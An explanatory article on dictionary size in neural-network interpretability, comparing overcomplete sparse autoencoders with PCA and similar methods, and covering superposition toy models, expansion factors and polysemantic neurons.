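# Overcomplete and undercomplete concept representations in neural network interpretability

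## Dictionaries, atoms and dimensions

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, and people can rarely tell what any single number represents. Researchers therefore often start by rewriting the list in terms of other units, hoping that each unit will match a concept people can name, such as French text or an unclosed bracket.

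Methods for rewriting a network's activation vector differ in how many units they use. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which spread through language model research from 2023 on, usually have more units than the vector has numbers, sometimes hundreds of times more. Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), matrix factorization and clustering are older and usually have at most as many units as the vector has numbers. The number of units affects what counts as a concept. It also makes the two families hard to compare, because extra units give a method more freedom to fit the data.

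### Activations as weighted sums

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, each layer holds a vector of numbers called the *activation*. Its number of coordinates is the *dimension*, $d$. Most current language models are transformers, in which the vector can be taken from several places. The *residual stream* is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, so it contains what earlier layers have accumulated. The output of a single block inside a layer (an attention block, or a small feed-forward network called an MLP) contains only that block's contribution. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the choice of site as the first decision to make, because it determines what there is to decompose.

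The choice of which activations to study also fixes $d$, the number of coordinates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has 128 coordinates and whose MLP has 512 hidden units, or *neurons*. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Because some neurons respond to such unrelated inputs, researchers look beyond single coordinates to directions that combine many of them.

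A decomposition into directions has this form:

$$x \approx Dz + b = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m + b$$

Each $a_i$ is an *atom*, a direction in the $d$-dimensional space that represents one candidate concept. The atoms are the columns of the matrix $D$, the *dictionary*. The *code* $z$ lists one coefficient per atom and differs between activations, while the atoms and the offset $b$ stay the same. As Bricken and colleagues point out, the equation is an ordinary linear matrix factorization, and PCA and clustering fit it too. The methods differ in the number of atoms and in the conditions they place on the code.

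The number of atoms is the *dictionary size*, $m$. A dictionary is *undercomplete* if $m < d$, *complete* if $m = d$ and *overcomplete* if $m > d$, and the ratio $m/d$ is its *expansion factor*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the 512 neurons, which makes expansion factors of 1 to 256, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096 atoms, a factor of 8. (On the residual stream of the same model, 4,096 atoms would have been a factor of 32.)

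With fewer atoms than dimensions, the sums $Dz + b$ fill only a lower-dimensional affine subspace, and any part of an activation outside it is lost. If there are exactly $d$ atoms and none is a linear combination of the others, every activation has exactly one exact code. Adding more atoms to these gives every activation infinitely many exact codes.

Two numbers describe how a decomposition performs. *L0* is the count of nonzero coefficients in a code, usually averaged over inputs. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) measures the reconstruction $\hat{x} = Dz + b$ against the crudest possible alternative, which is to answer with the average activation $\bar{x}$ every time. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

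$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than using the average. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) explains that FVU can also exceed 1, which means the reconstruction is worse than using the average.

### Three vectors in a plane

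The smallest useful overcomplete dictionary has three atoms in two dimensions. Take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

They sum to zero. Adding the same constant $c$ to all three coefficients therefore adds $c(v_1 + v_2 + v_3) = 0$ to the reconstruction, which stays where it was. For the activation $x = v_1 + v_2$, every code of the form $(1 + c,\ 1 + c,\ c)$ is exact. Four of them are:

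| Code | L0 | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) | 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four have a reconstruction error of zero, so no measure of reconstruction can separate them. Something else has to.

One option is to compute the coefficients with a formula. For any three or more equally spaced unit vectors in the plane, Reams and Waldron's *Isometric Tight Frames* gives a redundant representation of $x$ in which each vector's coefficient is its inner product with $x$, multiplied by 2 and divided by the number of vectors. Here the formula produces the third row of the table, which also has the smallest sum of squares. The formula is linear and needs no search, but it gives all three atoms nonzero coefficients for an activation that two atoms can represent. A person using it to find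 out which concepts are present would conclude that all three are, to some extent.

A sparsity rule gives a different answer. Suppose that coefficients cannot be negative, as in most SAEs, and that we choose the exact code with the fewest nonzero entries. Then $c$ cannot be below zero, and any $c$ above zero makes all three entries nonzero, so the rule selects $(1, 1, 0)$. For any point in the plane, we can take any nonnegative code and subtract its smallest coefficient from all three to get the unique nonnegative code with at most two active atoms. Minimizing the sum of the coefficients gives the same code, since each unit of $c$ adds 3 to the sum.

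Allowing negative coefficients changes the sparsest code to $(0, 0, -1)$, because $v_1 + v_2$ and $-v_3$ are the same vector. If $v_1$ stands for French, $v_2$ for legal text and $v_3$ for recipes, the nonnegative code describes the activation as French legal text, and the signed code describes it as a negative amount of recipe. The geometry doesn't determine which description is right. Preferring the nonnegative code assumes that the network's concepts are either absent or present to some degree, with no opposite.

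Suppose the activations in this example are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, equally often. A single atom with a signed coefficient leaves an FVU of 0.5, whichever way it points. The pair $v_1, v_2$ is a complete dictionary and brings the FVU to zero, but it can express $v_3$ only as $-v_1 - v_2$, so the average L0 is 4/3. Adding $v_3$ as a third atom leaves the FVU at zero, lowers the average L0 to 1 and removes the need for negative coefficients.

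### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input. In an ordinary autoencoder, the hidden layer is a bottleneck with far fewer units than the input has dimensions, so the network can reconstruct the input well only by keeping the information that matters most. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) compares such a bottleneck to a PCA with the same number of dimensions. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, PCA attains the lowest possible reconstruction error.

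A sparse autoencoder replaces the narrow layer with one that can be much wider than the input, provided that only a few units are active for any one input. The intuition, from Peng and colleagues, is that a single sentence contains only a few of the many concepts that a whole corpus may cover. Without the limit on active units, a wide layer would be useless, because a network with $2d$ atoms, one pointing each way along every coordinate axis, could copy any activation perfectly using nonnegative coefficients. Its "concepts" would just be the original coordinates, split by sign.

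The forward pass starts by subtracting the offset $b$ from the activation. The *encoder* multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per atom and adds a bias, which yields $m$ scores. An activation function then sets most of the scores to zero. The classic choice is ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

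The alternative, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest. After that the *decoder* forms the weighted sum of atoms, $\hat{x} = Dz + b$, exactly as in the decomposition above. Training adjusts the encoder, the atoms and the biases together, over millions or billions of activations, to lower a loss. For the ReLU version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

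where $\|z\|_1$ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to reconstruction.

L0 measures the quantity of interest, the number of active atoms. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. Penalizing L1 instead is workable but has two side effects. First, halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active atoms. Fixing the atoms at unit length prevents this. Second, the penalty makes coefficients too small, an effect called shrinkage. If $x - b$ is exactly one unit-length atom, the loss for a coefficient $z$ on that atom is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$ rather than at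 the correct value of 1.

TopK avoids both problems. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at OpenAI with squared error as the main loss. They built sparsity into the activation function, so they could choose L0 directly, as $k$, instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. At equal sparsity, their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than the ReLU ones. The value of $k$ has to stay well below the dimension $d$, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$. Delisle and Tan use $m = 4d$ and $k = 64$, which is fairly typical.

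A limit on the number of active atoms can leave more than one solution. In the plane, with $k = 3$, the codes $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 1)$ both satisfy the limit and have zero error. Delisle and Tan found a similar problem in language models whose activations vary mostly along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction from one atom that points along it, or from several that tilt away from it and whose sideways parts cancel (as $v_1$ and $v_2$ do around $-v_3$). Training runs that differed only in their random initialization learned different sets of atoms. In GPT-2, an average of only 6.4% of the 50 atoms that mattered most to the model's predictions had a close match in another run. Tilted atoms need larger coefficients to produce the same reconstruction, so an L1 penalty discourages them. Adding this penalty to the TopK loss raised the average to 94.9% and changed L0 and reconstruction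 error by less than 1% each. This seems like good evidence that the atoms an SAE learns depend on the sparsity rule as well as the data.

The encoder is also a shortcut, because it produces the code in one pass without searching for the best one. Take an encoder for the three-vector dictionary whose rows are the atoms themselves, with zero biases. Given $v_1$, it computes the scores $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ and returns $(1, 0, 0)$, which is right. Given $v_1 + v_2$, it returns $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$, which has the right atoms but half the right coefficients. Other weights and biases can fix this case, but no ReLU encoder of this form gets all three single atoms and all three pairs exactly right. An SAE's error on an activation may therefore come from its dictionary or from its encoder, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing the two separately.

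The stated dictionary size $m$ is an upper limit on the number of candidate concepts, because some atoms stop being active on any input during training. Gao and colleagues call an atom dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of the atoms in a dictionary died. With better initialization and an extra loss term that reactivates dead atoms, 7% were dead in their largest SAE.

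### From images of nature to language models

Sparse coding over a learned dictionary comes from research on vision. In 1996, Olshausen and Field proposed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that any natural image is a sum of a few elements from a large set. Using small patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, they minimized squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. SAE losses still have these two parts. The learned atoms looked like short edges at particular places, angles and scales, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance, an FVU of 0.10.

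That dictionary had 192 atoms for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so by pixel count it was undercomplete. The paper noted that the algorithm also allowed overcomplete dictionaries, because the sparseness term forces a choice between overlapping atoms. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied that case. They defined overcompleteness relative to the *effective* dimensionality of the input, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates when the input hardly varies in some directions. Interpretability papers usually just count coordinates. Olshausen and Field also noted that an overcomplete sparse code is not a linear function of its input. In the plane example, the codes of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ add up to $(1, 1, 1)$, but $v_1 + v_2 + v_3$ is the zero vector, whose sparse code is $(0, 0, 0)$.

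Olshausen and Field ran a separate optimization for each image patch to find its code. Researchers later applied dictionary learning to word embeddings and then to transformers. The first dictionary for transformers, from Yun and colleagues in 2021, was undercomplete. An interim report by Sharkey and colleagues later used a sparse autoencoder to find an overcomplete one in a small transformer. The approach became widely known in the autumn of 2023 through two papers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, with $d = 512$ and $d = 1024$. Their main comparison of interpretability used an expansion factor of 2. Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a paper on the 512-neuron MLP.

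Both groups looked for more directions than dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues first tried several classic dictionary learning methods. They chose the SAE's cruder encoder partly because they needed a method that could scale to 8 billion activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read out, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own MLP layers. SAEs soon scaled further, and by June 2024 Gao and colleagues had trained one with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4.

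## Why sparse autoencoders have more atoms than dimensions

An overcomplete dictionary takes more compute to train than a complete one, and its codes are no longer unique. The usual reason for using one anyway is the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts' directions must then overlap, but a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular. Extra atoms also make codes sparser and make up for the fact that most SAEs can't use negative coefficients. Both of these would be reasons to use a large dictionary even if the network held no more than $d$ concepts.

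### Storing five concepts in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew in advance what the concepts were. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per concept. A number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. Each concept $i$ also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much errors on it count. The network has to squeeze the $n$ numbers through a smaller number of dimensions, $d$, and then recover them:

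$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores concept $i$. The network reverses the layout of an SAE, with a wide input and output and a narrow hidden vector $h$. This vector corresponds to the activation that an SAE would decompose into concepts.

A network with two dimensions and five concepts of unequal importance stored more of the concepts when they were active less often. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network of this kind never gains from storing more concepts than it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

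To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two competing parts. For the version without a ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more concepts. The second is *interference*, the error that one concept causes in the reading of another when their directions aren't perpendicular. With the ReLU, and with only concept $i$ active at full strength, the interference term for concept $j$ becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$. A negative inner product now adds no error, because the ReLU turns the false reading into zero, and a slightly negative bias $b_j$ can also remove a small positive reading. The three vectors at 120 degrees from the earlier example benefit from this because each pair has a cosine of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. They are also the best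 arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse concepts in two dimensions.

Storing more concepts than dimensions only works while the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important concepts, each active with probability $p = 1 - S$. It could store the first concept exactly and always output the mean of the second, which gives an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could store the two in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$. It then recovers either concept perfectly when only one is active, but the two partly cancel in $h$ when both are. The expected loss, with zero biases, is $p^2/3$. If the concepts are always active, dropping one is better, with a loss of 0.083 against 0.333. At $p = 0.1$, sharing the dimension is better, with a loss of 0.003 against 0.031, or about nine times lower. The two losses are equal at $p = 4/7$.

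Elhage and colleagues compared three outcomes for a concept: it goes unlearned, shares dimensions with other concepts, or has a dimension to itself. They varied the concepts' sparsity and relative importance, and found sharp boundaries between the outcomes both by formula and by training networks. In a larger experiment, with 30 dimensions and 400 concepts of equal sparsity and importance, the number of dimensions per stored concept stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity, because the trained networks stored concepts in pairs, as opposite directions along a single dimension.

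Another of their experiments bears more directly on the choice between SAEs and PCA. They had a network store six concepts in two dimensions. The concepts came in three pairs, and both members of a pair were always active together. When concepts were active 5% of the time or less, the network stored all six separately. As activity became more common, pairs began to merge into single directions, each the principal component of its pair, and above about 25% all three pairs had merged. PCA-like storage therefore suits correlated concepts that are often active, while superposition suits rare ones.

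To test whether networks can compute with concepts as well as store them, Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. With dense inputs, each neuron processed a single input. When each input was active only 0.1% of the time, every neuron processed several, and the network still computed useful approximations.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that it has done so in a language model, because the experimenters themselves supplied more concepts than dimensions. They thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that the world, too, probably contains far more variables than a network has dimensions, and that any one image or text involves only a few of them. That seems plausible,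 but a network can leave most of those variables unrepresented, as the toy network did when its inputs were dense. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs aren't conclusive evidence of superposition either. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues argue that such neurons can arise even when a network has room for every concept.

Still, the toy models had a large influence. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits the study of superposition with leading to SAEs. Elhage and colleagues had listed finding an overcomplete dictionary as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Another was to train networks without superposition, which they expected to hurt performance.

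### How many directions fit

A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. It holds many more if the directions can overlap slightly, and a short calculation gives how many.

If $v$ is a fixed unit vector and $u$ is a unit vector drawn at random, the chance that their cosine is at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. This chance equals the fraction of the unit ball's volume occupied by points whose direction has a cosine of at least $\varepsilon$ with $v$. For $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.7, these points fit inside a ball with center $\varepsilon v$ and radius $\sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}$, whose volume is a fraction $(1-\varepsilon^2)^{d/2} \le e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the unit ball's.

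Now draw $N$ random unit vectors. They form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair has a cosine above $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding these up, the chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is less than

$$N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

This upper bound on the chance of failure equals 1 when $N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$. The actual chance is then below 1, so at least one set of $N$ vectors must have all its cosines within the limit. With a tenth as many vectors, a random draw works more than 99% of the time.

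For $d = 768$, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the formula gives about 2,200 vectors at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, only about three times the number of dimensions, and about 32 million at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, over 40,000 times the number of dimensions. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it gives only 7, even though 768 perpendicular vectors satisfy the limit. Below about $\varepsilon = 0.19$, this argument doesn't guarantee more directions than there are dimensions. High-dimensional spaces do have room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, but at the widths of real models, the number this argument guarantees depends heavily on $\varepsilon$.

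Having room for the directions is also not enough, because the network has to read the concepts back. Suppose it reads concept $i$ by taking the inner product of the activation with $W_i$, a unit vector. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the result as

$$W_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j$$

where the sum is crosstalk from the other active concepts. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. If 20 other concepts are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical crosstalk is $\sqrt{20} \times 0.036 \approx 0.16$. A threshold can deal with that. With 400 active it is about 0.72, and an absent concept will often look present.

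The number of concepts that are active at once therefore matters much more than the number of directions available. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point using a theorem from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from a small number of measurements. When each concept is active with probability $p$, recovering $n$ concepts from $d$ dimensions requires $d$ to be at least some constant times $n p \log(1/p)$. For a fixed $p$, the number of concepts can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The constant is unknown, but if it were 1, a network could hold about 4 concepts per dimension at $p = 0.1$ and about 116 at $p = 0.0013$, the frequency of Arabic script in the training data of Bricken and colleagues. The theorem applies only loosely to the toy networks, and even more loosely to a transformer. Still, if superposition happens in language models, expansion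 factors in the tens or hundreds are easier to justify with this theorem than by counting directions.

Training alone doesn't push an SAE's atoms to spread out as much as they could. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned four versions of a 65,536-atom SAE on math problems. The SAE was for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Three of the versions had a penalty on the squared cosines between atoms. The version without a penalty ended with the most overlap, and the overlap fell steadily as the penalty grew. The paper also gives a Welch bound, which is a lower limit on the average overlap of any set of unit vectors. For 65,536 vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's residual stream, it implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.0205. Random directions would have about 0.0208, so they are already nearly as spread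 out as possible by this measure.

That result concerns the SAE, and the network's own directions might be better spaced. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold doesn't describe what an SAE learns. It only removes the objection that superposition has no room for the extra concepts.

### Fewer active atoms per activation

With a complete dictionary, each activation has only one exact code, and nearly all of that code's coefficients are nonzero unless the activations happen to align with the atoms. The code for one token in GPT-2 would contain about 768 nonzero numbers, so it would be no easier to read than the activation itself.

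Extra atoms help because they increase the number of possible combinations of a few atoms. If a code may use only $k$ atoms, the activations it can rebuild exactly form flat $k$-dimensional slices of the space, one for each choice of $k$ atoms. For $k = 2$, a dictionary of 512 atoms has 130,816 slices, and one of 4,096 atoms has 8,386,560, about 64 times as many. In general, multiplying the number of atoms by 8 multiplies the number of slices by at least $8^k$. With more slices, one is more likely to pass close to a given activation.

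Zhao presents this benefit together with superposition: if there are many concepts and few are active on a given token, an overcomplete code can represent the activation without using every coordinate. The benefit can also occur without superposition. For example, a network might store just two concepts, French and legal text, as perpendicular unit directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, so that a French contract produces the activation $u_1 + u_2$. A dictionary with only those two atoms needs both to represent it, with an L0 of 2 and coefficients that sum to 2. If the dictionary also has a unit-length atom halfway between them, it can represent the same activation with that atom alone, using a coefficient of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so an L1 penalty and a limit on active atoms both favor including the third atom, provided that French contracts are common enough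 to justify it. The dictionary then has three atoms in two dimensions, although the network stores only two concepts.

Widening an SAE can keep improving its reconstruction at the same L0, with no natural stopping point. A dictionary with one atom for every distinct activation in the training data would be a lookup table with an L0 of 1 and no error. Better reconstruction from a wider SAE at the same L0 is therefore weak evidence that the network holds more than $d$ concepts, because we should expect some improvement whatever the network holds.

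The size of the improvement is more informative. If activations are pure noise, they are equally likely to point in any direction. In $d = 512$ dimensions, with a code that may use only one atom, the best match among $m$ randomly placed atoms accounts for at most about $2\ln(m)/d$ of an activation's squared length. That bound is 2.4% for 512 atoms and 4.6% for 131,072, so having 256 times as many atoms doesn't even double it. Large gains from extra atoms must therefore come from structure in the activations. That structure might be superposition, but it might also be many common combinations of concepts, such as French contracts.

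### Signed axes and nonnegative codes

PCA describes an activation with signed coefficients. If one of its axes runs from informal to formal text, a coefficient of $-2$ means very informal and $+2$ means very formal. A ReLU SAE has no negative coefficients, so it needs one atom for each end:

$$c\,a = \max(c, 0)\,a + \max(-c, 0)\,(-a)$$

Splitting a signed axis into two opposite atoms doesn't increase L0, because at most one of the two coefficients is nonzero. But it doubles the number of atoms, so an ordinary basis of $d$ signed axes becomes a dictionary of $2d$ atoms without any change in what it describes.

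If an SAE has only $d$ atoms and they are perpendicular, nonnegative codes reach only a fraction $1/2^d$ of the directions around the offset $b$. That is a quarter of all directions in the plane and less than a thousandth in ten dimensions. The SAE can partly avoid this limit by moving $b$. Suppose a concept has a neutral value of $0$, which occurs 90% of the time, and values of $-1$ and $1$, which each occur 5% of the time. If $b$ is at the $-1$ end, a single atom with coefficients of 0, 1 and 2 reconstructs all three values exactly, but it is active 95% of the time, mostly for the neutral value. With $b$ at the neutral value, two opposite atoms are active a combined 10% of the time.

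The smallest dictionary that can reach every direction with nonnegative coefficients has $d + 1$ atoms, not $2d$. The three vectors in the plane are an example. But the smaller dictionary makes representations less sparse. It needs both $v_2$ and $v_3$ to represent $-v_1$, while a dictionary of opposite pairs needs only one atom.

The argument applies fully to the residual stream, whose coordinates can be positive or negative. Bricken and colleagues instead studied 512 MLP neurons after their ReLU, where no coordinate is negative. These neurons are already a nonnegative code with 512 atoms, so there is no need to double the number of atoms.

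For the residual stream, though, an SAE needs an expansion factor of at least 2 to represent a full signed basis in its sparsest form. Cunningham and colleagues used a factor of 2 in their main interpretability comparison. Their SAEs may well have learned something quite different from a signed basis, but the number of atoms alone doesn't show that they learned more than $d$ concepts. Comparing PCA with $d$ components to an SAE with $d$ atoms is also unfair, because the SAE would need $2d$ atoms to represent the same axes.

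In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the two concepts in an opposite pair varied independently, so storing both in one dimension was superposition. The concepts in a language model aren't known beforehand, so two opposite atoms found by an SAE could represent two unrelated concepts that rarely occur together or the two ends of one concept. The geometry and the reconstruction error are the same in both cases. Coherence can't distinguish them either, because it uses absolute cosines and so gives any opposite pair the maximum value of 1, even though the two atoms are never active together. If every atom belongs to such a pair, counting atoms gives twice as many concepts as dimensions, while counting axes gives no superposition.

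### The sizes that researchers choose

Bricken and colleagues used superposition to argue for a large dictionary. If the MLP layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, then the atoms must outnumber the neurons, and the code must be sparse because sparsity lets a network store that many concepts. This argument doesn't determine how many atoms to use. They picked a one-layer transformer partly because it was likely to contain fewer concepts than a larger model, so a fairly small dictionary might cover them all, and they tried a wide range of dictionary sizes.

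*Towards Monosemanticity* tested how much of the layer each dictionary captured by replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the damage to the transformer's predictions. Compared with setting all the activations to zero, the dictionary with 4,096 atoms avoided 79% of the damage, and one with 131,072 atoms avoided 94.5%. The paper warned that these percentages probably overstate how much the dictionaries capture, since a layer of zeros is an especially bad baseline. The sparsity argument predicts the larger dictionary's improvement with or without superposition.

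As the dictionaries grew, rarer atoms kept appearing, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that they hadn't found all the concepts in even this tiny model. Broad atoms also split into several narrower ones, which led them to suggest that finding the "correct" number of atoms matters less than it seems. The stated sizes are somewhat inflated by atoms that are rarely or never active. In the dictionary of 4,096, they found 168 atoms that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active less than once in a million examples and behaved oddly. Leaving those out gives 3,636 atoms and lowers the expansion factor from 8 to about 7.

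Dictionaries for larger models cover a similar range. Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models, includes several sizes for the same layer:

| Dictionary | $d$ | $m$ | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, main analysis | 512 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Bricken and colleagues, largest | 512 | 131,072 | 256 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, smallest | 3,584 | 16,384 | 5 |
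| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, smallest | 2,304 | 16,384 | 7 |
| Miller and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 65,536 | 28 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, largest | 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 455 |

The Gemma rows all refer to the residual stream. The same 16,384 atoms give a smaller expansion factor in the wider model, so a dictionary's size alone doesn't show how overcomplete it is. The factor for the 16 million atoms that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 can't be calculated, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's width.

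In 2022 Elhage and colleagues guessed that a large language model might need a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than its number of neurons, and they expected this to be a major engineering problem. They were right that size would be a problem, because an SAE has an encoder row and a decoder column for every atom. The largest Gemma 2 2B dictionary in the table has about $2 \times 2{,}304 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \approx 4.8$ billion weights and covers one layer of the language model, which has about 2.6 billion weights in total. A dictionary's size therefore probably depends more on the available computing power than on how many concepts anyone thinks the network holds. The sizes are also nearly always powers of two, which suggests that they aren't estimates of the number of concepts.

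## Whether networks hold more concepts than dimensions

The superposition argument for overcomplete dictionaries depends on real networks storing more concepts than they have dimensions, which toy models can't establish. For years the main evidence from language models was that many single neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In 2026 several groups challenged this evidence, reporting that most neurons are interpretable, at least when strongly active. The implications for the choice of dictionary are not straightforward, because a transformer layer contains two spaces of different sizes and "more concepts than dimensions" could refer to either.

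### Two spaces in each layer

An MLP reads the residual stream, which has $d$ coordinates, and turns it into a longer list of $n$ neuron activations, $a_1, \dots, a_n$. It then converts the list back into $d$ coordinates and adds the result to the residual stream:

$$y = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n$$

Each $w_i$ is a fixed vector with $d$ coordinates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret a neuron as a steering vector whose coefficient depends on context. The neuron can add more or less of $w_i$, or subtract it, but it can't add anything else.

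The equation has the same form as the decomposition an SAE learns, with the vectors $w_i$ as atoms and the activations as the code. The hidden layer has one dimension per neuron, so the neurons are a complete dictionary for it. The layer's output has only $d$ dimensions, so the same neurons are an overcomplete dictionary for the output, with an expansion factor of $n/d$ and no reconstruction error.

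| Model | $d$ | Neurons per layer ($n$) | $n/d$ | Neurons in all layers, divided by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 12,288 | 3 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 3.5 | 112 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 10,240 | 4 | 136 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 21,504 | 4 | 248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 25,600 | 5 | 320 |

The last column applies to the end of the residual stream, which has accumulated the output of every layer. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, all of which write into the same 4,096 dimensions. The neuron count comes from the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records how the model answers "Who are you?" when each neuron in turn is pushed up or down.

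Most current models use gated neurons, whose activations can be negative as well as positive. The activation is a product, $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the inner products of the input with two different weight vectors. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and

$$a \approx gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

The activation is then strongly positive for inputs along the sum of the two weight vectors, and strongly negative for inputs along the gate vector minus the other vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are roughly perpendicular, and count each neuron as two units, one per sign. Other researchers call the two signs a neuron's *poles*. Counting poles doubles the ratios in the table. The two poles of a neuron respond to different inputs, so they may well represent two concepts,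 whereas splitting a PCA axis into two opposite atoms adds no concepts.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, traces the evidence for polysemantic neurons to vision models. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Geva and colleagues later found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

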